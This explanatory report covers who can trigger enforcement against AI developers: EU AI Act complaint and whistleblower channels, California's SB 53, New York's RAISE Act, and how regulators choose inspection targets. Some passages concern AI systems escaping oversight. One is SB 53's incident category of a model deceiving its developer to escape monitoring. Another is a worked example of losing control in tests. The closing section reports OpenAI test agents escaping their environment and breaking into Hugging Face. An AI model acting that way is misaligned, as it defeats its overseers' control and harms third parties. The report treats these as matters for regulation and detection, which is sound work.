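# Who can trigger an investigation of an AI developer: users, civil society, whistleblowers, private suits and regulators

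## How enforcement starts, and why it matters who can start it

AI developers must obey a growing body of law. Data protection law governs the personal data they train on, and consumer law forbids them to mislead their customers. In the European Union, the AI Act adds duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind leading chatbots. Enforcement means finding breaches of these laws and holding developers accountable for them. Regulators do much of this, and courts do the rest.

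Every case has a trigger, the event or legal act that starts an investigation or a suit. A regulator can trigger a case itself by opening an own-initiative investigation, which requires no complaint. Otherwise the trigger comes from an outsider, who may be a user, a campaigning organisation, an employee of the developer, a business customer or an injured person who goes to court.

Regulators have too few staff to watch every product, so the breaches they examine depend largely on the reports they receive. Whoever can start a case therefore has some influence over which companies have to defend themselves, and against which accusations.

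### The stages of a case

A full case goes through detection, reporting, triage, investigation, sanction and court review. Italy's case against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took three years. On 20 March 2023, four months after the chatbot's launch, a data breach let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. The Garante, the Italian regulator that enforces the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), began investigating on 30 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). It also issued an emergency ban, and in November 2024 it decided on a fine of €15 million. Its main finding, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI went to court, and on 18 March 2026 the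 Court of Rome annulled the decision. The court held that the Garante had no jurisdiction over OpenAI, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains, but it did not clear the company of the alleged violations.

Outsiders can do most at the beginning of such a case. They often detect the problem because they use the product, as when people noticed strangers' conversation titles in ChatGPT. They can then send a tip, which is just information, or make a complaint, which formally alleges a breach and can be filed only by someone the law permits. Some regulators make complaining very easy. *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2024), the procedural rules of the US Federal Trade Commission, lets anyone complain through a website, by telephone or in a signed letter, with no set form.

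The regulator then triages the reports, deciding which to investigate and in what order. The FTC, for example, turns away private disputes that do not tend to harm the public. A report that the regulator rejects usually goes no further, and the person who sent it may never learn why.

Once an investigation opens, the regulator takes over because it has powers that no outsider has. The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which are compulsory orders to produce documents, testify or answer questions in writing. If it then has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it can bring charges before an administrative judge or, for some remedies, go straight to a federal court (FTC, 2025). Depending on the regime, a regulator may order a company to stop a practice, fine it or restrict its access to the market. A court may then review what the regulator did, and in the Italian case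 the court undid the result of all the earlier stages.

Companies and complainants often have unequal access to court review. For example, a company that receives an FTC order can ask a court of appeals to overturn it, but the person whose complaint prompted the case cannot, because the FTC's rules do not treat a complainant as a party to the proceedings.

### The ladder of outsiders' powers

The FTC's complainant stands on the lowest rung of a ladder. Each higher rung leaves the regulator less freedom to do nothing.

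| What the outsider can do | What must follow |
|---|---|
| Send a tip | Nothing. The regulator may ignore it. |
| Receive a reply | The regulator must answer, sometimes by a deadline, but need not investigate. |
| Obtain a decision that a court can review | The regulator must decide on the complaint, and a judge can set a bad decision aside. |
| Sue in the government's name | A court takes up the case, although the government may step in. |
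| Sue in one's own name | A court must rule on the claim, whatever the regulator thinks of it. |

The more a complaint or suit can compel, the fewer people tend to have standing, the legal entitlement to file it. Anybody can send a tip, but the right to a reply may belong only to designated organisations. One example is the super-complaint, which such an organisation files about a systemic problem and a regulator must answer by a deadline. Britain has had such a system for complaints about the police since 2018. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends similar treatment under the EU's law on online platforms for complaints from "trusted flaggers", bodies with recognised expertise in spotting illegal content.

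Some real rules fall between rungs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets a downstream provider (a company that builds its own AI system on a general-purpose AI model) state its views before the Commission closes proceedings that began with the provider's complaint. That is more than a reply but less than a right to have a judge review the Commission's decision.

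The third rung lets outsiders act as a check on the regulator as well as the company. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) criticised an early draft of the AI Act for lacking this. Under that draft, only those with obligations under the law could challenge a regulator's decisions, which excluded people affected by an AI system. The paper argued that the draft therefore created no pressure from below to counter weak enforcement. It added that elsewhere in EU law, complaints had been pivotal in building case law when regulators were reluctant to take on powerful technology firms. But a right to complain does not give a regulator the staff or the will to act on complaints, and the paper also described data protection law, where affected people can complain, as a field of "inaction and paralysis".

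At the top two levels, an outsider can bypass the regulator's triage. In a qui tam suit, a private person, called the relator, sues in the government's name and receives a share of whatever the government recovers. A private right of action is a right, granted by a regulatory statute, to sue the violator directly in one's own name.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists studied the choice between looking for trouble and waiting for reports of it long before AI regulators faced that choice. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) called the first method "police patrols" and the second "fire alarms". They were responding to a common charge that the US Congress must have lost control of the government agencies it oversees because it spent so little effort watching them.

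In a police patrol, Congress itself reads documents, commissions studies and holds hearings. With fire alarms, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups do the watching, for instance by giving them access to information and standing to challenge an agency's decisions in court. *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of lecture slides by Magazinnik, explains why legislators should prefer alarms. Members of Congress want to win re-election, so they seek credit and avoid blame. Alarms shift the work of watching to others and direct attention to problems that constituents already care about. McCubbins writes in *Abdication or Delegation?* that a patrol may uncover problems that no voter cares about, which brings the legislator no electoral benefit. On this view, Congress may still be in control when it appears inactive, because agencies know that someone will raise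 the alarm if they stray.

Much of this carries over to agencies that oversee companies. An AI regulator, too, depends on parties who know more than it does. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) lists three sources of information for a legislator, and the regulator has the same three: its own monitoring, reports from the company it supervises, and reports from informed third parties. Monitoring is expensive. A developer knows most about its own models but has reasons to withhold bad news. Recruiting third parties costs the regulator little, but they may have their own aims.

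The motive applies less well to regulators. A legislator in the 1984 argument can overlook a problem that no voter feels, but a regulator has to enforce a statute that also covers harms the victims have not noticed. Alarms also take Congress almost no effort in that argument, whereas a regulator has to read and sort them and, on the higher rungs of the ladder, answer them. The case for alarms is weaker for AI regulators than it was for Congress, and it depends heavily on how much regulators can learn from each alarm.

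### When an alarm informs

Lupia and McCubbins built a model to answer that question. A legislature must choose between an existing policy and an agency's new proposal, but it does not know how good the proposal is. A third party who does know reports that the proposal is better or worse than the existing policy, but may be lying. A verifier then reveals the truth with probability *v*, and a third party exposed as a liar incurs a penalty *t*. Before choosing, the legislature can also spend resources to find out for itself. One can replace the legislature with a regulator deciding whether to investigate a company.

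The expected cost of a false complaint is the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. If the penalty is €100,000 and the regulator exposes one false complaint in five, lying costs €20,000 on average. That deters a competitor who would gain €5,000 from a false complaint, but not one who would gain €1 million. When the regulator receives a complaint, it can therefore infer only that the complaint is true or that the complainant had more than €20,000 to gain by lying. It may know enough about the complainant to rule out the second possibility.

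A penalty for lying is one of four conditions that help a listener learn. Another is shared interests, since people who want the same outcome have little reason to mislead each other. The possibility of verification also helps, partly because it discourages lies. Lastly, an action that takes visible effort carries information, since few people go to great trouble over nothing. Outside extreme cases, none of these conditions is necessary or sufficient by itself, but a listener learns nothing when all four are missing. One way to get verification is to let opponents check each other's claims. Every enforcement case has such an opponent, because the accused company has every reason to expose a false claim.

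A regulator can rely least on the condition of similar interests. In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on the model, Bawn (1994) argues that the groups who sound alarms are the winners and losers from regulation, so their views will nearly always be more extreme than those of the agency or Congress. Bawn also notes that an organised group has the expertise to understand what it sees and a reputation to lose by lying, while an unorganised group must first put resources into understanding the matter and has no reputation to protect. A consumer association that files every year is in the position of an organised group, and a single angry user is in that of an unorganised one.

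Bias can make alarms less useful even when nobody lies. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews work on clients of public services, who complain when an official refuses them a benefit but stay silent when the official grants one they should not get. It also describes a "boy who cried wolf" problem in the courts, where a dissenting judge with extreme views may raise the alarm over marginal errors so often that the higher court stops listening. The paper's own analysis concerns elections, and finds that a challenger's warnings about an incumbent can be very informative, provided that voters can check them with almost no effort.

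The effort it takes to complain matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 model releases breach the rules. While complaining takes some effort, people complain about 60% of the breaches and 6% of the compliant releases. Then complaining becomes almost effortless, perhaps because a chatbot can draft a fluent complaint in a minute, and the rates rise to 90% and 45%.

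| Per 1,000 releases (invented figures) | Complaining takes effort | Complaining is nearly free |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about the 20 breaches | 12 | 18 |
| Complaints about the 980 compliant releases | 59 | 441 |
| All complaints | 71 | 459 |
| Chance that a complaint points to a breach | 17% | 4% |

Six more breaches now produce a complaint, but each complaint is a much weaker sign of a breach. A regulator with the staff for 71 investigations could at first pursue every complaint and find 12 breaches. If it now picks 71 of the 459 complaints at random, it will find about three. It would find one or two by inspecting 71 releases at random, so investigating complaints now finds only about twice as many breaches as random inspection.

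Screening complaints is an alternative to making them hard to file again. If a quick check, such as a demand for a reproducible test result, weeded out nine in ten of the unfounded complaints and none of the sound ones, 18 sound complaints and 44 unfounded ones would remain. The chance that a complaint points to a breach would rise to 29%, and the regulator could investigate them all and find 18 breaches, more than it found when complaining was hard. A real check would pass some unfounded complaints and reject some sound ones, and a demand for technical proof would shut out many ordinary users. Even so, making complaints easy to file does far less damage when their claims are easy to check.

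### What outsiders cannot see

All of this depends on someone outside the company being able to see the breach. With advanced AI they often can't, because much of the risk arises inside the developer before release. A user may notice that a chatbot has leaked a conversation, but has no way of knowing that the developer skipped a safety test or has been using a more dangerous model in its own research for months. Outsiders may find out if an experiment affects someone else's computers, but only after the harm has begun.

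The EU's procedural rules of July 2026 suggest that developers hold much of the evidence. When the European Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, it may demand as much access as the developer's own employees have to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and to the infrastructure that hosts it. No complainant has such access. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists four outside sources of information for enforcing the AI Act: alerts from a scientific panel, reports by whistleblowers, and complaints by citizens and by downstream providers. Citizens and downstream providers generally meet a model only after its developer has offered it to them. A whistleblower, a person who reports wrongdoing they learned of through work for or with an organisation, may have been present when the developer decided to skip a test.

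If half of the 20 breaches in the invented example had happened before release, out of users' sight, users could have reported at most ten, however easy it was to complain. So a lack of user complaints is weak evidence that a developer is following the rules, and an enforcement system that relied only on those complaints would gradually come to focus on the harms users can see.

### Scaling and capture

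Two tests help in comparing the triggers. The first is whether a trigger scales, meaning that as cases multiply, the people who receive them can still tell which are sound and act on those at a bearable cost. The hypothetical regulator with 459 complaints and staff for 71 investigations fails this test until it finds a quick way to identify the sound complaints. Europe's data protection authorities have faced similar pressure. The first official evaluation of the GDPR, in June 2020, recorded a significant increase in their work, with more complaints, breach notifications, investigations and cross-border cases, according to a report by FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights.

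The second test is capture, where enforcement serves a private or political interest instead of the public interest. In the familiar version, a regulator grows too close to the industry it oversees, partly because it needs the industry's information and partly because, as McCubbins observes, long legal fights with richer opponents would exhaust its budget. Outsiders who can start cases offer a way round such a regulator, but they can also serve private or political interests. A competitor may complain to slow a rival down, and a politician with influence over a regulator may press it to pursue one company and spare another.

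## Who can set off a case under the AI laws now in force

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, now bind AI developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European law gives outsiders many more ways to start a case than the American ones. But even in Europe, ordinary users and campaigning organisations cannot formally complain that a developer has neglected its core duties for a general-purpose model.

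The gap exists because the AI Act separates models from systems. An AI system is a product, such as ChatGPT, that runs on a trained model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models. National authorities enforce the rules for most systems, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

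In July 2026 the EU put the AI Office in sole charge of some systems as well. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, but a national authority still supervises a customer-service bot that a small company has built on OpenAI's model. National authorities also supervise some systems in sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure, policing, banking and the courts.

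| Who may report | About what | Anonymously? | What the authority owes in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, through the AI Office's general complaint tool | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside its remit |
| Anyone, to a national authority | Other AI systems | Depends on the country | It must take the complaint into account, under its own procedures |
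| Downstream providers, to the Commission | Developers' duties for general-purpose models | No | The same as the general tool, plus a chance to comment before the Commission closes proceedings that the complaint began |
| People with a professional connection to the company, through the whistleblower tool | General-purpose models, and systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes | Contact and progress updates through a secure inbox |
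| National authorities, to the AI Office | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No | Within four months, notice that it will act or its reasons for not acting |
| The EU's scientific panel, by majority vote | Models that may pose an EU-wide risk or belong in the Act's top risk class | No | A decision within two weeks of a complete alert |
| Anyone, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | The law does not require a name | Nothing. The office may review the report. |

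### Complaints about AI systems

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation file a complaint if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act. Complainants need no special interest in the matter, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, so a consumer group can complain about a chatbot that none of its members has used. For systems under the AI Office, people complain through the European Commission's online form, the AI Act Complaint Tool. They must give their name and contact details, state the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged breach in detail.

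Complainants get little in return. The AI Office issues a reference number, keeps the complaint confidential and tells them if the matter is outside its remit. With their consent, it may pass the complaint to a national authority. It does not promise to rule on the complaint or to explain why it has not acted. The law requires little more. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, authorities must take complaints "into account" when they monitor the market and handle them under their own procedures.

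The Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital rights organisation, criticises this reliance on national procedures because protection may differ between countries. It contrasts Article 85 with the GDPR, which sets out a detailed complaint system and rights to go to court and claim compensation. A complaint under Article 85 gives outsiders little more power than a tip does.

A complaint can lead to an intrusive investigation, but the AI Office decides whether to act on it. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Office may use its powers over AI systems on its own initiative or after an Article 85 complaint, even before it formally opens an investigation. It can order a company to explain how a system works, inspect its premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. If the company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income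 or turnover for each day of delay.

For now, complaints can mainly cover the Act's bans and transparency duties, because its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They will apply from December 2027 to systems that screen job applicants, for example, and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Since 2 December 2026, a new ban has prohibited companies from offering systems designed to create sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers general image generators when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Complaints suit this ban well because a complainant can describe how a system produced an image, and the AI Office can test whether the safeguards fail again.

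National authorities get a better answer from the AI Office than the public does. An authority with good reason to suspect a breach by a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to look into it. The Office must give the request "utmost account" and reply within four months, with reasons if it declines to act. A user or campaigning group might therefore do better by persuading a national authority to make the request. But the authority has to send it through its country's single point of contact, and Marcelin found that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming these contacts, the Commission's list contained only eight of the 27.

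### The missing complaint about models

Articles 53 to 55 set out the main duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. They cover technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against attack. The Commission tells people not to use the general tool to report breaches of any of these duties.

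A novelist who finds that a developer has published no summary of its training data therefore has no formal way to complain. The same is true of a safety organisation whose own tests suggest that a developer released a dangerous model without evaluating it properly. Both can write to the AI Office, but their letters would only count as tips.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act covers complaints about a breach of any provision of the Act, but it directs them to market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products on the market. The Commission supervises models under a separate part of the Act, where only downstream providers have a right to complain. When EU legislators rewrote the AI Office's powers over systems in July 2026, they did not change either complaint provision.

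One possible justification, given in the European Commission's *Recital 170* in the Act's preamble, is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights an AI system has harmed. Those remedies do not help much with Articles 53 to 55, because a developer that skips a safety evaluation may not harm anyone right away, and nobody can use the remedies until someone is harmed.

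A stronger justification is that outsiders cannot see most breaches of these duties, such as a skipped evaluation. The summary of training data is an exception, since anyone can look it up. The AI Office would need only minutes to check a complaint that a summary is missing, so it could accept such complaints from anyone with little risk of being overwhelmed.

People inside the company can report breaches of all these duties. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports about model developers, and people can send documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The Commission launched the tool in November 2025, according to Pingen in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, and documented it alongside the two complaint channels in July 2026. It is open to people with a professional connection to the company, including employees, contractors,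 shareholders and members of management bodies. Outside researchers and users without such a connection may not use it, even if they have good evidence.

### Complaining about a supplier

Downstream providers are the only outsiders with a formal right to complain about a model developer. Under Article 89(2), they must identify the developer's point of contact, describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why they think the developer broke them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also requires them to show why they qualify as downstream providers, sign the form and email it, and encourages them to attach evidence.

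Companies that build on someone else's model are well placed to notice certain breaches. A firm building a medical assistant, for example, needs to know what the model can and cannot do, and it will notice if the developer withholds that information. As PPC Land observes, such a firm previously had little beyond its bargaining power, but it can now take the dispute to EU regulators.

A firm that builds its product on another company's AI model may hesitate to file a complaint against that company because it depends on it. The supplier could raise its prices, delay the firm's access to new models or favour a competitor, and the firm might struggle to prove that any of this was retaliation. Changing suppliers may mean rebuilding the product. The Commission also keeps complainants' personal data for ten years after it closes a file, and accused companies can see the file to defend themselves,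 according to PPC Land's report on the complaint channel's privacy statement.

The European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 limit an accused developer's access to the case file. The developer sees nothing in the file until the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. It then receives the documents mentioned in those findings, with business secrets and other confidential details removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts working for the developer may read the full file, but they may not share its contents with their client. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

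Those safeguards leave the complainant exposed in two ways. By volunteering documents, a person agrees that the Commission may grant access to them under these rules. A developer may also recognise an unnamed complainant from the facts, particularly if the two have already argued about them.

An invented example shows why companies may not file useful complaints. Suppose that better documentation would be worth €30,000 to each of 500 companies that use a model, so that one successful complaint would gain them €15 million in total. Each company sees a 5% chance that complaining would lose it €1 million in business, an expected loss of €50,000. That is more than the €30,000 it would gain, so each company stays silent and hopes that another will complain.

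A trade association could complain on behalf of many companies, but an association that offers no AI system of its own is not a downstream provider. The Commission could lower the risk by accepting anonymous complaints, as it does from whistleblowers, but anonymity would make it harder to confirm that complainants qualify and to judge what they might gain from a false claim.

The category of downstream provider may also be wider than its name suggests. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, it covers anyone who provides an AI system that integrates a model, including their own model, and the system may be free of charge. Read literally, this would include a campaigning organisation that releases a free app built on a model. It would also include a rival developer with its own chatbot, since Article 89(2) does not require the complainant to be a customer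 of the accused company. A rival has much less to fear from that company than a customer does, and more to gain from slowing it down. The AI Office decides which complainants are eligible, so it could interpret the right to complain more narrowly.

### The scientific panel's alert

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of outside experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The European Commission has recruited 60 experts to the panel. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. It does not have to allege that anyone has broken the law. The panel can therefore act on a danger that Articles 53 to 55 do not clearly cover, which no complainant can do.

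At least 31 of the panel's 60 members, a majority, must vote for an alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) justifies this threshold by citing the possible consequences for the developer. Any member can begin preparing an alert, but the European Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who pursue an alert on their own initiative must do the work unpaid.

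They may also lack the evidence to do so. The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but a third of its members must first authorise the request. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. Outside groups might supply some of the missing evidence at a public hearing with interested parties, which the panel's chair may request if at least three members want one. A campaigning organisation could use the hearing to present evidence that it cannot submit as a complaint.

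The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete alert whether to take action or close the matter. It can extend this period by asking the panel for more information, because the alert does not count as complete until the panel provides it. The AI Office must give reasons if it refuses to request documents for the panel, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

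Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but it does not have to. The Act's preamble suggests a stronger effect, describing alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*), but a preamble cannot override an article. In practice, the AI Office would find it hard to dismiss a warning that 31 independent experts had endorsed. The majority rule makes alerts credible and limits their number, but it works poorly in emergencies, when a few specialists may recognise a danger before most of their colleagues do.

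### From a report to a fine

The Commission has wide discretion over how to handle a complaint or an alert about a model. Its procedural rules let it investigate before it opens formal proceedings, including by demanding documents or evaluating the model. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures at this stage, including a ban on making the model available. To do so, it needs a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that on its face shows a breach. A downstream provider with convincing evidence could therefore, in principle, get a model taken off the market before formal proceedings begin.

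The European Commission opens proceedings when it is considering a fine. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, but the court may also increase it.

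A downstream provider has the right to comment before the Commission closes proceedings, and could use it to point out evidence that the Commission has overlooked. But the right exists only once proceedings are open, so the Commission can look into a complaint and drop it before then without hearing the complainant. Users who complain about a system have no equivalent right, even after the AI Office has opened an investigation.

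Delay can also end a case, because the Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. The clock restarts when the Commission requests information or takes another investigative step, up to a normal limit of ten years in total. A complaint does not restart the clock, so the Commission loses the power to impose a fine if the AI Office leaves the complaint unread for long enough.

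### California and New York

American law relies much more on developers to report themselves. SB 53 requires them to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their risk assessments and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

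The law also requires the office to set up a channel through which anyone, not only developers, can report critical safety incidents, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack. A report must include the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, and must state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

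Members of the public will seldom have much to report. For example, one type of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Employees might witness that, but users almost never would. Members of the public are also unlikely to know whether the developer was using the model internally at the time.

The channel is also limited to reports of incidents and does not accept reports of broken rules. A developer may ignore its published safety framework without causing an incident. An organisation that suspects this, as the Midas Project did when it alleged a breach of SB 53, can publicise its evidence or send it to the state's attorney general. Only the attorney general, not users or organisations, can sue for the law's civil penalties.

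The Office of Emergency Services must report to the state legislature by 1 January 2027 on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report should provide the first official figures, but it may omit an incident reported by the public if the office never reviews that report.

New York followed California's approach, including enforcement by the attorney general, according to JD Supra. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Davis Polk explains that this office and the attorney general will each enforce parts of it against large developers. The department may pass incident reports to the attorney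 general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so a developer's own report could trigger a case against it.

Private parties again cannot sue directly because the act creates no general private right of action, according to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The amendment also made a public suit less threatening by cutting both maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act's additional duties for large developers apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would be less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

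In both states, then, an outsider who wants a penalty has to persuade a public official to act, and neither law gives the outsider any recourse if an attorney general declines. Congress could change this by assigning enforcement to a federal agency, creating private suits or displacing state law. ML Strategies, a consulting firm, points out that the states have legislated without a comprehensive federal framework in place. If Congress overrode SB 53 without creating a new reporting channel, Californians would lose the limited one they have.

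## Investigations that regulators open themselves

A regulator that acts on its own initiative can pursue breaches that outsiders cannot see or have no right to complain about. But it has the resources to investigate only a few possible breaches, so it has to choose which ones.

Workplace safety inspectors face an extreme version of this problem. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces. Even with help from state agencies, it can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

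### How regulators choose their targets

| Method | How the regulator chooses | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | By lot, from a list of companies or sites | No particular kind of breach, but many visits go to companies that comply |
| Risk scores | By predicted harm, usually based on past records | Companies that under-report harm, and dangers that have not yet caused any |
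| Routine information requests | By putting the same questions to a whole group of companies | Whatever the questions do not cover or the answers leave out |
| Incident reports | By following up failures that companies must report | Failures that a company has not noticed or considers too minor to report |
| The news | By following up what victims, researchers or journalists publish | Failures that stay inside the company |

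The first three methods are police patrols in McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, while incident reports and news stories are fire alarms. A regulator that opens a case after reading about a scandal has legally acted on its own initiative, but someone else found the problem. The number of own-initiative investigations is therefore a poor measure of how much a regulator patrols.

If a regulator selects companies for inspection at random, no company can be sure of escaping, and nobody can steer the choice towards a rival or away from a friend. Researchers can also measure whether inspections work by comparing inspected companies with the rest, because only chance determines which are inspected. However, random selection can look wasteful because it ignores everything the regulator knows about the companies.

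### Evidence from workplace inspections

The best evidence comes from California, where the workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but that the agency had not picked. The study looked at how injuries changed over time in each group, according to the US Department of Labor's review.

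Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries than the control group and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. These figures imply that the average injury cost about 19% less. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firm survival.

These results partly answer the common objection that inspections destroy jobs. With about 400 firms in each group, the study could have missed a small job loss. Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) covered single-plant firms, so the findings may not hold for large companies with many sites. The study may also understate the benefits of inspection, because firms in the control group knew that an inspector might come and some may have improved safety for that reason.

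A second study, Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), looked at how an agency should choose its targets. OSHA ran a programme for workplaces with two to four times the average US injury rate and allocated some of the inspections at random, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The study found that each inspection led on average to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years. This was again a 9% drop, which implies about 27 serious injuries per workplace over that period without an inspection.

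Johnson and his colleagues then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by inspecting different workplaces. If it had chosen those where a visit would probably prevent the most injuries, it could have prevented up to 4,800 per 1,000 inspections instead of 2,400. A simpler rule was to inspect the workplaces with the most expected injuries. This can pick different workplaces, because a very dangerous one may change little after a visit, but it would have prevented nearly as many injuries.

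OSHA did not try either rule, so these gains are estimates from past data. They also depend on injury rates that employers report themselves. Johnson and colleagues examine in separate appendices whether those reports are valid and whether the results apply outside the random sample. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns against relying on injury rates alone. OSHA's enforcement data showed that this approach sent inspectors to many firms that fully complied. It also missed firms that reported inaccurately or whose dangerous conditions had not yet caused grave harm.

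### What carries over to AI

That last weakness would be serious for a regulator of advanced AI. Workplace injuries are common enough to train a statistical model, but the worst accidents an AI regulator has to worry about are rare or have never happened. No comparable experiment has tested inspections of AI developers, and the workplace studies give no reason to think the 9% figure would apply to them.

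An AI regulator has a big advantage over OSHA because so few companies develop the most advanced models that the regulator can question all of them. Its problem is choosing what to examine inside each company, which may run thousands of tests and use unreleased models in its own research.

Random selection could work there too. Suppose a developer ran 1,000 tests last year and lost control of its model in 80 of them. An inspector who read the records of 30 tests chosen at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of the 80. If the developer had lost control in only five tests, the chance would fall to 14%. Random checks therefore tend to expose frequent failures but miss rare ones. They also require complete records and an inspector who can recognise a loss of control in them.

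### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It has the same powers whether it selects a company at random or acts on a news report. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes an escalating process in which the Office first demands documents and then evaluates the model, possibly using independent experts. If the Office finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to comply, reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

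The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it evaluates a model or requires changes. If the developer offers commitments that address a serious risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Binding commitments could fix a problem much faster than a fine that the company challenges in court, but only if they are specific enough for the Office to check.

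Three weeks after gaining its powers, the Commission used them for the first time, asking AI developers for information about their safety practices. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the requests to the news outlet Euractiv, which reported them in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said the Commission had left some developers out because it was already in close contact with them.

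The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It approached developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. This is the clearest example so far of a regulator checking compliance with the AI Act on its own initiative. Officials could see which summaries were missing, although Euractiv had already reported that many developers had provided little or no information.

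A developer must answer a formal request. If it does not, the Commission can send another and then fine it. The developer therefore has some time to delay after the first request, and it can gain more by answering promptly but vaguely, because officials first have to identify what the answer omits.

### How the Hugging Face incident came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit, OpenAI claims that it learned only then, days later, that it had lost control.

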